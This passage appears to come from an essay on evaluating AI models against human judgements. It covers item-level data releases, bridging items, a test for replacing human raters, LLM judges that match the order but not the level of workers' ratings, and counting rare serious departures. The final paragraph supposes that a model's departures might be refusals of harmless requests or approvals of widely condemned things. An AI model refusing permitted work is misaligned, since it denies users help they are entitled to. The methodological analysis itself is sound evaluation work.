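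5. **Keep the consensus items, and list every departure from them.** Häge and Hug's argument for counting decisions without a vote is the basis for keeping them. Listing the departures goes further than anything in the UN debate, because a count of consensus decisions doesn't distinguish a procedural resolution from one on human rights.

6. **Publish the answers item by item.** *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this, and its OpenEval archive, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, shows that it is feasible. The UN offers good evidence of the benefits. Häge could replace S with kappa in a published study of war, and other scholars could add missing votes, because the record shows how each state voted. The individual human answers matter as much as the model's. With only a majority label for each item, nobody could have calculated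 the held-out column or HCA for the invented dataset.

The third and sixth steps conflict. Once a developer publishes bridging items, later models may train on them, and a rise in agreement could then reflect memorised answers. A sensible compromise would be to publish the other items and keep the bridging items private until they go out of use.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Main measure | Result in the invented dataset |
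| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing a human rater | Agreement within a panel before and after the model replaces a person, overall and by group | A passes, B narrowly fails |
| Comparing models | Difference on the same items, stratum by stratum | A leads by 4.5 points on consensus items, B by 18 on contested ones |
| Tracking one model over time | Change on bridging items | Needs a second test |
| Detecting rare serious departures | Number, direction and content of departures from consensus | 4 for A, 40 for B |

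A model passes *AltRA-Test* if the evaluator can be confident that replacing one person on a panel of three with the model raises disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) by no more than 10%. In the invented dataset, replacing a person with A lowers disagreement by about 1%, and replacing a person with B raises it by about 11%.

So a model that guesses on every contested question can pass, because people agree so little on those questions that guessing lowers agreement only slightly more. Alpha among people is only 0.10 on the contested items, and *AltRA-Test* advises against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a random model starts to pass when it falls below 0.1. The result therefore supports using A on consensus items only. He and colleagues likewise recommend keeping human review for contested ones. But nobody knows which new items are contested until several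 people have answered them, so an evaluator would have to predict this from the subject of the question.

The test has done well on one set of labelled photographs. *AltRA-Test* tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on them. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Because photographs have right answers, this is weaker support for using the test on preferences. Calderon and colleagues' earlier test is an alternative when the same people have labelled every item and the evaluator wants to know which of those people the model can match.

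An evaluator comparing models has to decide whether matching the order of human ratings is enough or whether their level matters too. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with 7 the minimum for a usable summary. A judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same, but three summaries are usable by the worker's ratings and none are by the judge's.

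One study tested 33 versions of LLM judges on 4,501 workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Of these, 25 put at least 60% of pairs in the same order as the workers did. But the share of responses that the judges rated acceptable ranged from 3% to 98%, while the workers rated 61% acceptable. A judge can therefore be adequate for comparing two models but useless for estimating how often either is good enough. Even the best judge ordered only 65.8% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 64.3% achieved by a simple statistical model that was trained on workers' ratings and used only the words in each response. Any comparison should include a baseline like this.

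Reliability coefficients can also mislead evaluators who use them to compare judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. A common coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for Claude's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers varied in quality, not how well the judge marked them. Zhu recommends always reporting the value an error-free judge would get on the same items alongside the judge's own, which takes one extra line of code.

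To track a model over time, an evaluator needs to separate changes in the model from changes in the test. If next year's test had 900 consensus items and 100 contested ones, model B would rise from 90% to 92.5% without changing, and an unchanged model A would rise to 94.8%. Scores on bridging items, which appear in both tests, would stay the same for both models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* chose its anchors from the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and an evaluator could similarly choose bridging items that vary least over time. For preferences, this means choosing questions on which people's answers are stable. Selecting for stability in the model's own answers would remove the changes the evaluator wants to find.

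None of the summary scores is much use for measuring rare serious departures. The evaluator needs many consensus items about dangerous situations, and must see no departures in about 3,000 of them to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The direction of each departure matters too. Claude's overall error rate in Zhu's study was 4.7%, but it credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its errors were also concentrated, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85. If most of model B's 40 departures were refusals of harmless requests, it would be annoying to use. If most were approvals of things that nearly everyone condemns, a developer should find out why before releasing it.
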